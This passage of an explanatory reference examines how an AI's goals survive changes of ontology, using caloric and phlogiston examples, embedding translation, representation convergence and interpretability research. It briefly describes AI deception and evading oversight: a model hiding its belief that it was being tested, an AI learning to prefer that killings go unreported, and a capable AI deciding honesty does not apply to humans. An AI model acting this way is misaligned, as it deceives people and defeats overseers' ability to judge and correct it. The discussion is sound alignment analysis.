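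Many pairs of observations have no natural latent, and even where one exists, the theorem doesn't settle which quantity a goal refers to. In a sealed box of gas, internal energy and entropy both rise with temperature, so anyone who knows one of the three can calculate the others, and the theorem treats them as the same latent. Suppose an agent wants as much caloric as possible in the box and can either leave the gas at 300 K or take an even chance of 200 K or 450 K. If caloric is energy, which is proportional to temperature, the gamble is better, because its average temperature is 325 K. If caloric is entropy, which rises with the logarithm of temperature, the two options are equal, because 200 × 450 = 300². An agent that takes caloric to be energy and one that takes it to be entropy can therefore translate each other's information perfectly and still rank the options differently.

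### Translation without a dictionary

The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that it is simple or that anyone can find it. Finding one is surprisingly easy for embedding models, which turn a text into a long list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Two such models give the same text completely different numbers. One way to learn a translation is to run thousands of texts through both models and match the resulting vectors, but in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha and colleagues (2025) learned one without any matched pairs.

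The program vec2vec has an adapter for each model and a shared translator that maps both models' vectors into a common space. It is trained to produce vectors that look like the second model's, to preserve the distances between texts, and to recover the original vector after translating it there and back. This round trip resembles de Blanc's use of two maps, one in each direction.

They tested the program on 65,536 texts, in batches of 8,192. For each text they compared the translated vector with all the genuine vectors in its batch and ranked them by closeness. The results for one pair of models were:

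| Method | Average similarity to the right vector (1 is identical) | Right text ranked first | Average rank of the right text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No translation | −0.03 | 0% | 4,169 |
| Optimal transport, an older matching method | 0.70 | 0% | 2,774 |
| vec2vec | 0.80 | 99% | 1.19 |

Guessing would give an average rank of about 4,100. The middle row shows that a respectable similarity score can be misleading, because the method scored 0.70 but almost never found the right text.

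This works despite Max Newman's objection that we can learn almost nothing from structure alone, because his objection depends on being free to choose any relation that fits the pattern. Here the relation is fixed in advance as closeness between vectors, and the pattern among thousands of texts is so detailed and irregular that very few ways of matching vectors between systems preserve it. The task may be simpler than Jha and colleagues assumed, since a follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses only linear transformations, which can rotate and stretch a space but not bend it.

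The test conditions were fairly favorable, however. Jha and colleagues trained and tested this version on texts from the same collection, and the embedding models had all learned from modern writing. The program also matched whole texts, and finding the vector for a paragraph about rust is easier than finding out whether another model has a concept of oxidation, let alone a different concept that plays the same role.

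### Do different models converge?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which gives a reason to expect translation to get easier. It holds that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. The name comes from Plato's idea of a single reality behind appearances. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that Huh and colleagues tested the hypothesis by checking whether different models place the same items close together.

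One way to compare how two models arrange the same items is to count shared neighbours. A researcher gives both models the same 1,000 items, lists each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model, and counts how many appear on both lists. Two unrelated models would share about 0.1 neighbours per item by chance. Global measures instead compare the whole arrangement, including how far apart distant items are.

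Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. One cause is that researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 chances of a high score, and two 48-layer networks give 2,304. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the items so that each was paired with the wrong partner, and measuring the similarity that remained by chance. After this correction, most of the global convergence disappeared. Items still had similar neighbours across models, but the distances between those neighbours no longer matched well.

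That seemed to leave only local agreement. But in October 2026 Shi, Han and colleagues showed in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can remove the global trend because of how it treats the best match over many layers. They consider global convergence an open question, and point out that the evidence for the original hypothesis came from neighbour overlap, which is too weak a form of agreement to support a claim about one common representation. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the global and local measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so differences between their results are hard to interpret.

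Local agreement is still useful for translation. If two models agree on the neighbours of "carbon", an engineer who has found carbon in the first has a good idea where to look for it in the second. But *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, and warns that without a better account of what a representation is about, researchers may mistake a chance correlation for a representation. Models that learn from the same internet can also agree because they share its mistakes. Fresnel and MacCullagh both believed that light travels in a mechanical ether, and two networks trained on the physics of 1840 would presumably have agreed on this too.

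Most of these comparisons use models of still images or text, but an agent with a goal also needs to predict what its actions will do. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), convergence in models that predict the effects of actions is largely unexplored.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Comparing representations shows what information a network contains, but not how the network uses it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues studied use directly in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They simulated ten million solar systems with Newton's laws and wrote each one out as a sequence of positions. They then trained a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) with 109 million weights to predict the next position. Its predictions on new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (the maximum is 1).

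Had the network learned anything like Newton's concept of force? To find out, they gave it a little extra training in which the right answer was the force on a planet. A network that already used forces, or the masses and distances behind them, should have needed only a few examples. This one did badly. They then trained it on force strengths from 10,000 solar systems, applied it to five separate samples, and had a program search for the formula that best described its answers. In Newton's law the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance. The search found a different formula for each sample, including:

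- cos(cos(2.19*m*₁))
- sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁)
- cos(cos(e^*m*₂))

Three of the five formulas didn't contain the distance. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

The test was harder for the transformer than this comparison suggests. A planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, and the simulation left out the pull of planets on one another, so the positions contained very little evidence about the planets' masses. The transformer could still have learned that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, but it did not.

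Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in simpler worlds, including a corridor of five squares much like de Blanc's. The transformer learned to predict only legal steps. They then trained it on new tasks that depended only on which square the walker was on. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, it scored 0.48 for treating the same square alike when different routes led there, and 0.68 for telling different squares apart, so it had no reliable concept of "the third square" for a goal to refer to.

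Networks trained on the board game Othello often reconstructed a board that was wrong but had exactly the right legal moves. They had learned to distinguish positions only as far as their training task required. Two boards with the same legal moves can have different winners, so a goal such as "have more discs than the opponent" could go wrong inside a network that plays legally.

This limits what we can infer when two systems make the same predictions. A transformer and a physicist can agree about every orbit while only the physicist uses the concept of force. The natural-latents theorem is consistent with this, because it concerns what someone could calculate from a model's latents and doesn't imply that the model itself performs the calculation or has a part that stands for the result. A network's design seems to make a difference. Vafa and colleagues mention a 2023 experiment by Lemos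 and colleagues in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built in did recover his law of gravitation from orbits. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines the transformer's failure and argues that such built-in biases guide what transformers learn too.

### Models that have read only old books

A network that knew only old science would be a better test of whether concepts survive a change of theory. Several groups have now built language models from historical text:

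| Model | Latest text | Weights | Training text (tokens, or pieces of words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | before 1900 | not given | 22 billion |
| TypewriterLM | before 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion |
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946, depending on the version | 4 billion | 80 billion |
| Talkie | before 1931 | 13 billion | 260 billion |

The figures for Ranke-4B come from *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), and those for Talkie come from Willison's *Introducing talkie* (2026). Training from scratch matters because neither prompting a current model to behave as if it had an earlier cutoff nor training it further on old texts reliably removes what it knows. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) makes the point about prompting, and the finding on further training comes from work by Underwood and colleagues that *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes.

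Most tests so far check whether a model's knowledge fits its date. For example, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built a set of 2,344 historical events to measure TypewriterLM's knowledge and check whether later information had leaked in. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a much harder test that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in early 2026. The test would give an AI everything people knew before 1911 and check whether it arrives at general relativity by itself.

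GPT-1900 is the closest thing so far to a test on later physics. Its developer, Hla, gave it results that the physics of 1900 could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect and radioactive decay, and rewarded it for reasoning about why the old theory failed. The model card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* reports a score of 0.58 on the physics evaluation and recommends a later version instead. This is some evidence that a model can recognise problems in an old ontology. But someone who knew modern physics had picked out the experiments that mattered, and physicists in 1900 didn't have that help.

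De Bernardis (2026), in *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, trained a small network of 110 million weights on 2,851 general books, with passages about modern astronomy removed. He then trained a copy further on authors from before Copernicus, such as Ptolemy and Aristotle, who put a motionless Earth at the centre of the universe. Each version completed 1,680 sentences about the heavens and other subjects, and another AI model classified the answers. The general version mentioned a moving Earth in 8.3% of its answers, and the astronomical version in 5.7%. One continuation included the words "the whole earth moves on its axis", in a passage that made little sense.

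About 94% of the answers were only partly coherent, and De Bernardis himself finds no stable Sun-centred reasoning in them, so they don't show that the model rediscovered Copernicus's theory. The training text may also have contained the idea already, since filtering by keyword can miss hints in modern novels and histories, and Ptolemy and Aristotle both discussed a moving Earth in order to reject it.

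In the more informative second half of his experiment, he trained a modern model with seven billion weights on the same old astronomy, and it began to explain things by spheres and epicycles much more often. But within those old-fashioned answers, it favoured an Earth-centred universe about as often as before. The training had mostly changed how often the model spoke like a medieval astronomer, and its view of the Earth changed only as a side effect. An engineer who taught a modern model to use "phlogiston" fluently might similarly have taught it a style.

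None of these experiments takes a concept from an old model and looks for its counterpart in a newer one. A natural next step would be to apply a method like vec2vec to two models, one trained on text from before a scientific change and the other on text from after it. This would be difficult for phlogiston, because language models need billions of words and far less writing on chemistry survives from before 1775. De Bernardis faced the same problem, so he had to teach his network English from much later books. The move from ether to relativity would be easier to study, since Talkie's sources include scientific journals and patents up to 1930.

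### Can researchers find a concept inside a current model?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside networks. For years its most ambitious researchers hoped to break a network down into understandable parts and explain how they work together, which would have given engineers something close to a list of the network's concepts. Two leading teams have since moved away from that aim. Google DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and Anthropic's followed a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's team now favours work that can help with safety within about 6 to 18 months, because a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult while the need for practical tools has grown. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their written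 output is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing.

Researchers have had more success finding particular concepts in networks than explaining whole networks. When a network processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, or J-lens, converts an activation into a set of words that the model is representing at that point. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, such as a fact it must recall before it can answer.

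In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) produce whole descriptions instead. They train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. In pre-release checks of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and other methods supported this.

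Like other round trips, this one could in principle succeed with a private code, because the training rewards the two copies for rebuilding the activation, not for using words in their ordinary sense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, which suggests that the copies don't mainly rely on such a code. Lindsey says that translating activations into text is proving workable and that Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on it, but that the tools aren't reliable enough to be a main defence.

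Researchers at Goodfire are more optimistic about the original aim. Many in the field had given up on reading single neurons, a network's smallest working units, because of examples like one in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that such mixtures came mostly from fixable flaws in early networks, and that people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of weights. He calls this a working hypothesis. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) likewise find in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are predictable and that short descriptions fit them.

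One of their examples is a neuron that responds to Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes. "Colorado" is a good label for understanding the model's ordinary behaviour, but it would be risky to build a goal on it, because an agent trying to maximise the neuron's activity might find that tornadoes activate it more.

All these methods also describe a network in words people already have. An engineer can use them to look for "diamond" or "carbon" in a new model, and has a fair chance of finding it. If the model has replaced one of our concepts with something nobody has named, a tool can at best describe it in our vocabulary, as Priestley did when he called oxygen "dephlogisticated air".

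## Which counterpart should inherit the goal?

Suppose an engineer could read an agent's new model perfectly and found both energy and entropy where its old one had caloric. She would still have to decide which of them the agent should pursue. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* that if X turns out to consist of Y, we should value Y as we valued X unless we have a particular reason not to.

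He modelled the name on "saving the phenomena", the old rule that a new theory must reproduce familiar observations. Astronomers who put the Sun at the centre still had to explain why it appears to rise. Similarly, someone who prefers a warm summer to a cold winter should keep that preference after learning what heat is.

### If people valued warmth for its own sake

Yudkowsky asks us to imagine that people value warmth in itself. They want the world to be warm and wouldn't settle for feeling warm, just as we want our friends to be happy and not only to seem happy to us. Then physicists show that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Some people despair because they think this shows that heat doesn't exist, while others conclude that heat is real and has parts.

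Yudkowsky thinks the people who despair have mistaken a value judgement for a scientific finding. Physicists found that heat isn't a basic ingredient of the universe, but it doesn't follow that only basic ingredients are worth wanting, and nobody has to accept that claim. We don't usually call socks unreal because they are only woven threads.

He also explains that the despair comes easily because human emotions respond to a built-in picture of the world in which warmth is simple, so imagining tiny, fast-moving balls produces no pleasant feeling. He suggests picturing warmth whenever we picture fast-moving particles. He doesn't consider this self-deception, because warmth is fast-moving particles. As a check, he suggests asking what we would have valued if we had grown up knowing the physics and nobody had told us to be upset about it.

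The rule is convincing here partly because the example has only one candidate. Yudkowsky admits that the decision would be harder if we had lumped together the heat of a fireplace and the heat of chilli peppers. Both might inherit the old value, or we might care less about one once we learned how little they have in common. Caloric also has more than one candidate.

### Is the rule circular?

Yudkowsky says that we *should* keep valuing heat, but "should" is one of the concepts he wants to rescue. Many people think rightness is a basic property of certain acts, and he doesn't believe such a property exists. So he seems to be defending a doubtful concept by relying on it.

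His reply compares three agents:

1. A confused person, who values warmth, has learned the physics, and doesn't know what to make of it.
2. An agent that has stopped caring about warmth altogether.
3. An agent that values moving particles as the confused person values warmth.

An agent that no longer cares about warmth and an agent that values moving particles are both consistent, and neither wants to change. Consistency therefore doesn't determine which of them the confused person should become. Yudkowsky appeals instead to that person's intuitions, and expects most people to find it odd to end up valuing nothing. He adds that anyone who adopts the rule will then find that it supports itself.

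This last point is weak because the agent that gave up on warmth also approves of its own choice. The appeal to intuition is better, because a person deciding what to value has nowhere else to start. But it works only on someone who is still confused. AIXI-atomic, the diamond maximiser whose hypotheses contain only classical atoms, never has conflicting intuitions about diamonds. It has no more reason to start valuing real diamonds than we have to start valuing paperclips. The argument is therefore for engineers, who have to accept it before they build the agent.

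### Too many translations, or none?

In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change around a house. A prankster replaces its world model with one based on particle physics, and the robot crashes because its utility function takes coins and furniture as inputs, not particles. Dai asks why we assume humans can do better. Many people dislike arbitrary moral rules, so they would want a principled way to translate their values. But evolution put our picture of the world together piecemeal, and there may be no such way. In that case, Dai suggests, nihilism might be a legitimate response.

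A reader replied that we have too many possible translations, not too few, and that this is tragic only if we insist on exactly one. This is a good answer to nihilism, but it doesn't remove the arbitrariness, because someone still has to choose a translation. Dai notes that people mostly avoid choosing by keeping their everyday picture of the world and consulting physics when they need it, so they never have to decide which movements of particles count as pain. Avoiding the choice would be harder if people could run many copies of themselves on computers. Someone who wants everyone's interests to count equally would have to decide whether a thousand copies of one person count once or a thousand times.

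Another reader pointed out that something that doesn't exist, like caloric fluid, is much harder to deal with than something real but not fundamental, like heat.

### Three options for someone who valued caloric

Suppose that people had accepted the caloric theory and come to believe that the fluid itself was what made warm things good. Then physicists give up the fluid. Arbital describes three things these people could do:

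- They could give up, and stop valuing warmth.
- They could look for the nearest thing to caloric fluid, perhaps electricity, and value that.
- They could go back to what they valued before they believed in caloric, which was warmth, and find out what warmth really is.

Yudkowsky prefers going back, or "rewind and rescue", because the belief about the fluid came from a factual mistake and he sees no reason to preserve it. He compares the people who held it to a believer who thinks "good" means "what God wants" and then loses his faith. The believer could despair, look for the nearest thing to a god, or return to the moral feelings he had before he adopted the theory.

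Some beliefs about value don't need this treatment. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice believes in private property, then realises that property consists of atoms and that her body constantly exchanges oxygen and carbon dioxide with the atmosphere, which is public property. Her belief never depended on a mistake about atoms, so she can keep it and say that people own changing collections of atoms.

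Going back to earlier values also isn't always possible. Yudkowsky imagines aliens born feeling that their Hive Queen knows everything and that whatever she commands is right. If they discover that she doesn't know everything, they have no earlier values to return to, but they can obey queens who know a great deal or try to build one who knows more.

A machine built to maximise caloric would be in the same position as these aliens. Its designers liked warmth before they heard of caloric, but the machine never liked warmth. It could trace its goal back to warmth only if the designers recorded what they wanted caloric for, or if it could infer this from information about them.

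Moral error theorists, who believe that nothing is objectively right or wrong, have debated similar options. In *The 'Now What' Problem for Error Theory*, Lutz (2014) says that abolitionists would drop moral talk, as scientists dropped talk of phlogiston. Lutz would rather remove the assumption about morality that nothing satisfies and keep using the remaining "salvaged concept". He accepts that this might no longer be morality, strictly speaking.

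Lutz defends keeping the old words with a story about a scavenger hunt. Two people are looking for shapes with four equal sides, and one of them can't tell a rhombus from a square. Her partner sees a rhombus and says "There's a square." The word is wrong, but they find what they came for. If they had been looking for right angles, the same remark would have misled her. Likewise, which of caloric's properties we should keep depends on why anyone wanted caloric. Lutz concedes that his policy involves some deception. An agent that followed it could also mislead people, since engineers who hear that it has "secured the phlogiston" may imagine something quite different from what it has done.

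### "Increase the caloric in this gas"

Yudkowsky mentions caloric only briefly. The two cases that follow, one about caloric and the other about phlogiston, are this reference's own analysis.

Take one mole of helium (4 grams) in an insulated container at 300 K, and an agent with the goal of increasing the caloric in it. The agent can do one of two things:

- **Let the gas expand.** It opens a valve, and the helium rushes into an empty space as large as the one it already fills. The gas pushes against nothing and exchanges no heat, so its energy doesn't change. Its entropy rises by R ln 2 = 8.314 × 0.693 = 5.76 J/K, where R is the gas constant.
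- **Squeeze the gas.** It slowly halves the volume with a frictionless piston. No heat enters or leaves, so the entropy doesn't change. The temperature rises by a factor of 2^(2/3), from 300 K to 476 K, and the energy rises by 1.5 × 8.314 × 176, or about 2,200 J.

| | Change in energy | Change in entropy | Final temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion into empty space | none | +5.76 J/K | 300 K |
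| Slow compression | +2,200 J | none | 476 K |

The agent will let the gas expand if it takes caloric to be entropy, and compress the gas if it takes caloric to be energy. The physicists of 1820 could not have settled the matter. They would have said that compression adds no caloric and only forces latent caloric into the sensible state, but they would have had to contradict themselves about the expansion. No caloric entered the container, so the helium must contain as much as before. But Laplace assumed that the caloric in a gas depends only on its pressure and volume. A gas that reaches the same final state by pushing slowly against a piston has to absorb about 1,730 J of heat, so by that assumption the helium must contain more than before.

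The purpose of the goal helps more in choosing a counterpart. If the designers wanted warmth, the agent should squeeze the gas, because expansion leaves it at 300 K. It should also squeeze the gas if they wanted to drive an engine, because the squeezed helium can push the piston back and return the 2,200 J. Letting the helium rush into empty space wastes about 1,730 J of work that it could have done against a piston, in surroundings at 300 K. Entropy is the better counterpart for explaining Carnot's success, yet an agent that maximised entropy on his behalf would waste the work he wanted from heat.

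The agent may be able to avoid the choice by finding an action that increases both counterparts. If it lets the gas expand and then squeezes it back to its original volume, the gas ends up at 476 K with both the extra 2,200 J and the extra 5.76 J/K. The agent could have reached the same state by heating the gas, as anyone in 1820 would have done. If no action increases both, the agent needs an exchange rate between joules and joules per kelvin, which nobody has given it.

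### "Keep the phlogiston in the iron"

The goal of keeping iron from losing phlogiston carries over easily, because losing phlogiston corresponds to giving up electrons. The agent should now prevent the iron from oxidising. Under either theory, it should keep air and water away from the metal. A coat of zinc also works, because zinc gives up electrons more readily than iron does. A phlogiston chemist could have said that the zinc lost its phlogiston in the iron's place.

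The date of the translation still matters. An agent that adopted Lavoisier's chemistry in 1790 would have translated the goal as "keep oxygen away from the iron" and might have left the iron exposed to chlorine, which also corrodes iron.

"Stockpile phlogiston" is much harder to translate. If the agent gave up, the warehouse would stay empty. If it looked for the nearest thing to phlogiston, it might choose electrons, but it couldn't store them by themselves. When 200.6 g of mercury turns to calx, it loses enough electrons that two such collections, placed a kilometre apart, would repel each other with a force equal to the weight of about 34 billion tonnes.

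The agent could instead collect substances that give up electrons when they burn, but it would have to decide whether to measure them by mass or by volume. Hydrogen can give up about 18 times as many electrons per kilogram as iron, while iron can give up about 5,000 times as many per litre as hydrogen at ordinary pressure. Phlogiston chemists had no unit for amounts of phlogiston, so nothing in their theory favours either measure.

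Going back to the original purpose helps if there was one. Someone who wanted phlogiston for heating or smelting should be happy with charcoal, but someone who wanted to own the substance that escapes from fires can't, because it doesn't exist. Arbital introduces a related theory, about what people would want if they knew all the facts, with an example in which someone asks for orange juice and you know there is none in the refrigerator. Whether you should bring him lemonade depends on whether he is thirsty or following a recipe.

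### Why goals are harder to save than predictions

A chemist can drop an old model once a new one predicts better, but an AI may need the old one to make sense of its goal. John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, describes this dilemma for an AI trying to satisfy a person's values. People value things in their own model of the world, and some of those things may not exist. His example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy. The AI may predict badly if it plans with that person's model, but a better model may contain nothing that the person's values apply to.

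Experiments also don't correct goals the way they correct predictions. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky writes that "reality hits back at your wrong predictions", but not at a goal that fits all the test cases and fails beyond them. His example is human evolution, in which natural selection favoured only the traits that helped our ancestors pass on their genes, yet people now use contraception. Similarly, an agent that takes caloric to be entropy can predict everything the helium does while wasting the work the helium could have done.

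The best reply is that people can correct the agent. Engineers who see it wasting the helium can tell it to stop. Chemists also had to make choices that experiments couldn't settle. They classified isotopes by nuclear charge because it suited their work, and they could have changed the rule if it hadn't. This reply works as long as people can see and judge what the agent is doing, but Wentworth gives an example in which they can't. An AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks the pictures of mass graves low, and the AI learns to prefer worlds in which the killings go unreported.

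A maximiser also tends to leave the circumstances in which the old concept worked. Schurz's theorem guarantees a match only within the old theory's domain of success. A failed prediction can warn a chemist who leaves that domain, but an agent that wants as much caloric as possible has a reason to leave it and may get no warning. Whether it counts entropy or energy as caloric, it would end up with something that nobody who wanted caloric in 1820 had in mind. If it counts entropy, it will keep letting the helium expand, and after the volume has doubled ten times, the gas will be a thousand times thinner and no warmer. If it counts energy, halving the volume ten times would heat the gas to about 30,000 K, five times as hot as the surface of the Sun, assuming that the same formula still held.

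A 2021 follow-up to Wentworth's essay, also called *The Pointers Problem*, connects this difficulty with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once someone tries hard to maximise it. The follow-up argues that an approximation to what people value is almost never good enough for an AI to optimise.

Engineers could respond by giving the agent a fixed target rather than a maximum, such as helium at 350 K, and restricting it to methods that people already understood when they set the goal. Heating the gas is one such method, and it raises both energy and entropy. So Goodhart's law doesn't rule out every inherited goal. But the restriction would make an advanced agent less useful, because engineers usually want it to find methods they haven't thought of. The agent would also have to recognise when a method was unfamiliar, and a new method might differ from the old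 ones in a way that the goal's vocabulary couldn't express.

Engineers can't solve the problem by stating the goal in terms of structure alone, either. Max Newman showed that a bare pattern fits almost any collection of things. Scientists lose little by ignoring the contrived matches, but an agent can pursue whichever match is easiest to achieve. If its goal is to maximise "the quantity that leaves an ideal engine in the amount that entered", it could carry bags of marbles through the engine house, since as many marbles would leave as entered.

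Researchers could require a goal to refer to natural concepts, such as temperature, which different observers could each work out from separate parts of the world. That would exclude the marbles. But most of the examples that support this approach are easy. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) observes that work on natural latents keeps returning to ideal gases, dogs and biased coins, and very rarely considers friendship or goodness. It proposes a wider set of test cases, including monogamy and consciousness. One reader doubted that even "chair" is a natural concept, because what chairs have in common is that one person can sit on them. Requiring natural concepts wouldn't settle the helium case anyway, since energy and entropy both qualify.

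### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

Choosing a counterpart sometimes means deciding what matters. Arbital's page on the diamond maximiser discusses an agent that learns about neutrons and finds that some carbon atoms have eight of them instead of the usual six. These carbon-14 atoms form the same kinds of bond as ordinary carbon but are heavier. The programmers' definition of diamond doesn't settle whether diamonds made of carbon-14 count. Carbon-14 is also radioactive, and half of any sample turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years, so the agent has a reason to exclude it if it wants diamonds to last, but not if it only wants a lot of diamond today.

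The page compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person, meaning someone we should care about a great deal. People who know nothing about how minds work can treat a person as a single whole. Once they learn that a mind has parts, they find that chimpanzees have some of them. Chimpanzees can plan and feel empathy, but they have smaller frontal cortexes than humans and can't put one sentence inside another. Two people can agree about all of this and still disagree about how much a chimpanzee's suffering matters. Engineers who redefine "person" as anything with a large enough frontal cortex are therefore also deciding how the agent will treat chimpanzees, though they may think they are only tidying up a definition.

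Yudkowsky's default doesn't help with this. Under it, if a person turns out to consist of certain parts, we should value those parts together as we valued the person, but it doesn't specify how to value something that has only half of them.

The diamond maximiser can avoid its question by using ordinary carbon, which is far more plentiful, but we can't avoid the question about chimpanzees, because they already exist and our decisions affect them. Humans could one day be in the chimpanzees' position. A reader of *A Test Suite for Concepts* points out that people who set ant traps deceive the ants, yet we wouldn't call those people dishonest, perhaps because we don't think of ourselves as communicating with ants. If honesty applies only between agents at a similar level, a much more capable AI might understand the concept well and conclude that it doesn't apply to us.

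One of Yudkowsky's proposals is to leave such decisions to an AI that works out what people would want if they knew all the facts. Someone would still have to decide how many of people's present moral theories the AI should keep. Yudkowsky sees a case for discarding them, since he thinks most are incoherent, evil or both. But he also thinks some of our best moral beliefs depended historically on factual mistakes. Opposition to slavery, for example, owed a good deal to the belief that God created all souls equal. An AI that discarded every value with a mistake in its history might discard opposition to slavery too.

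He suggests that the right policy may depend on results that nobody can yet calculate, and that one person might look at the outcome and accept or reject it. He also raises the objection that the ancient Greeks might have rejected our world because we think so little of a glorious death in battle. The same objection would apply to a committee, or to engineers who record today what a goal is for, because they too would judge the future by present values. But engineers who keep control of an agent can at least revise what they wrote. When chemists encountered deuterium, they could change their minds about what made two atoms the same element, and a single accept-or-reject decision would give up that advantage.
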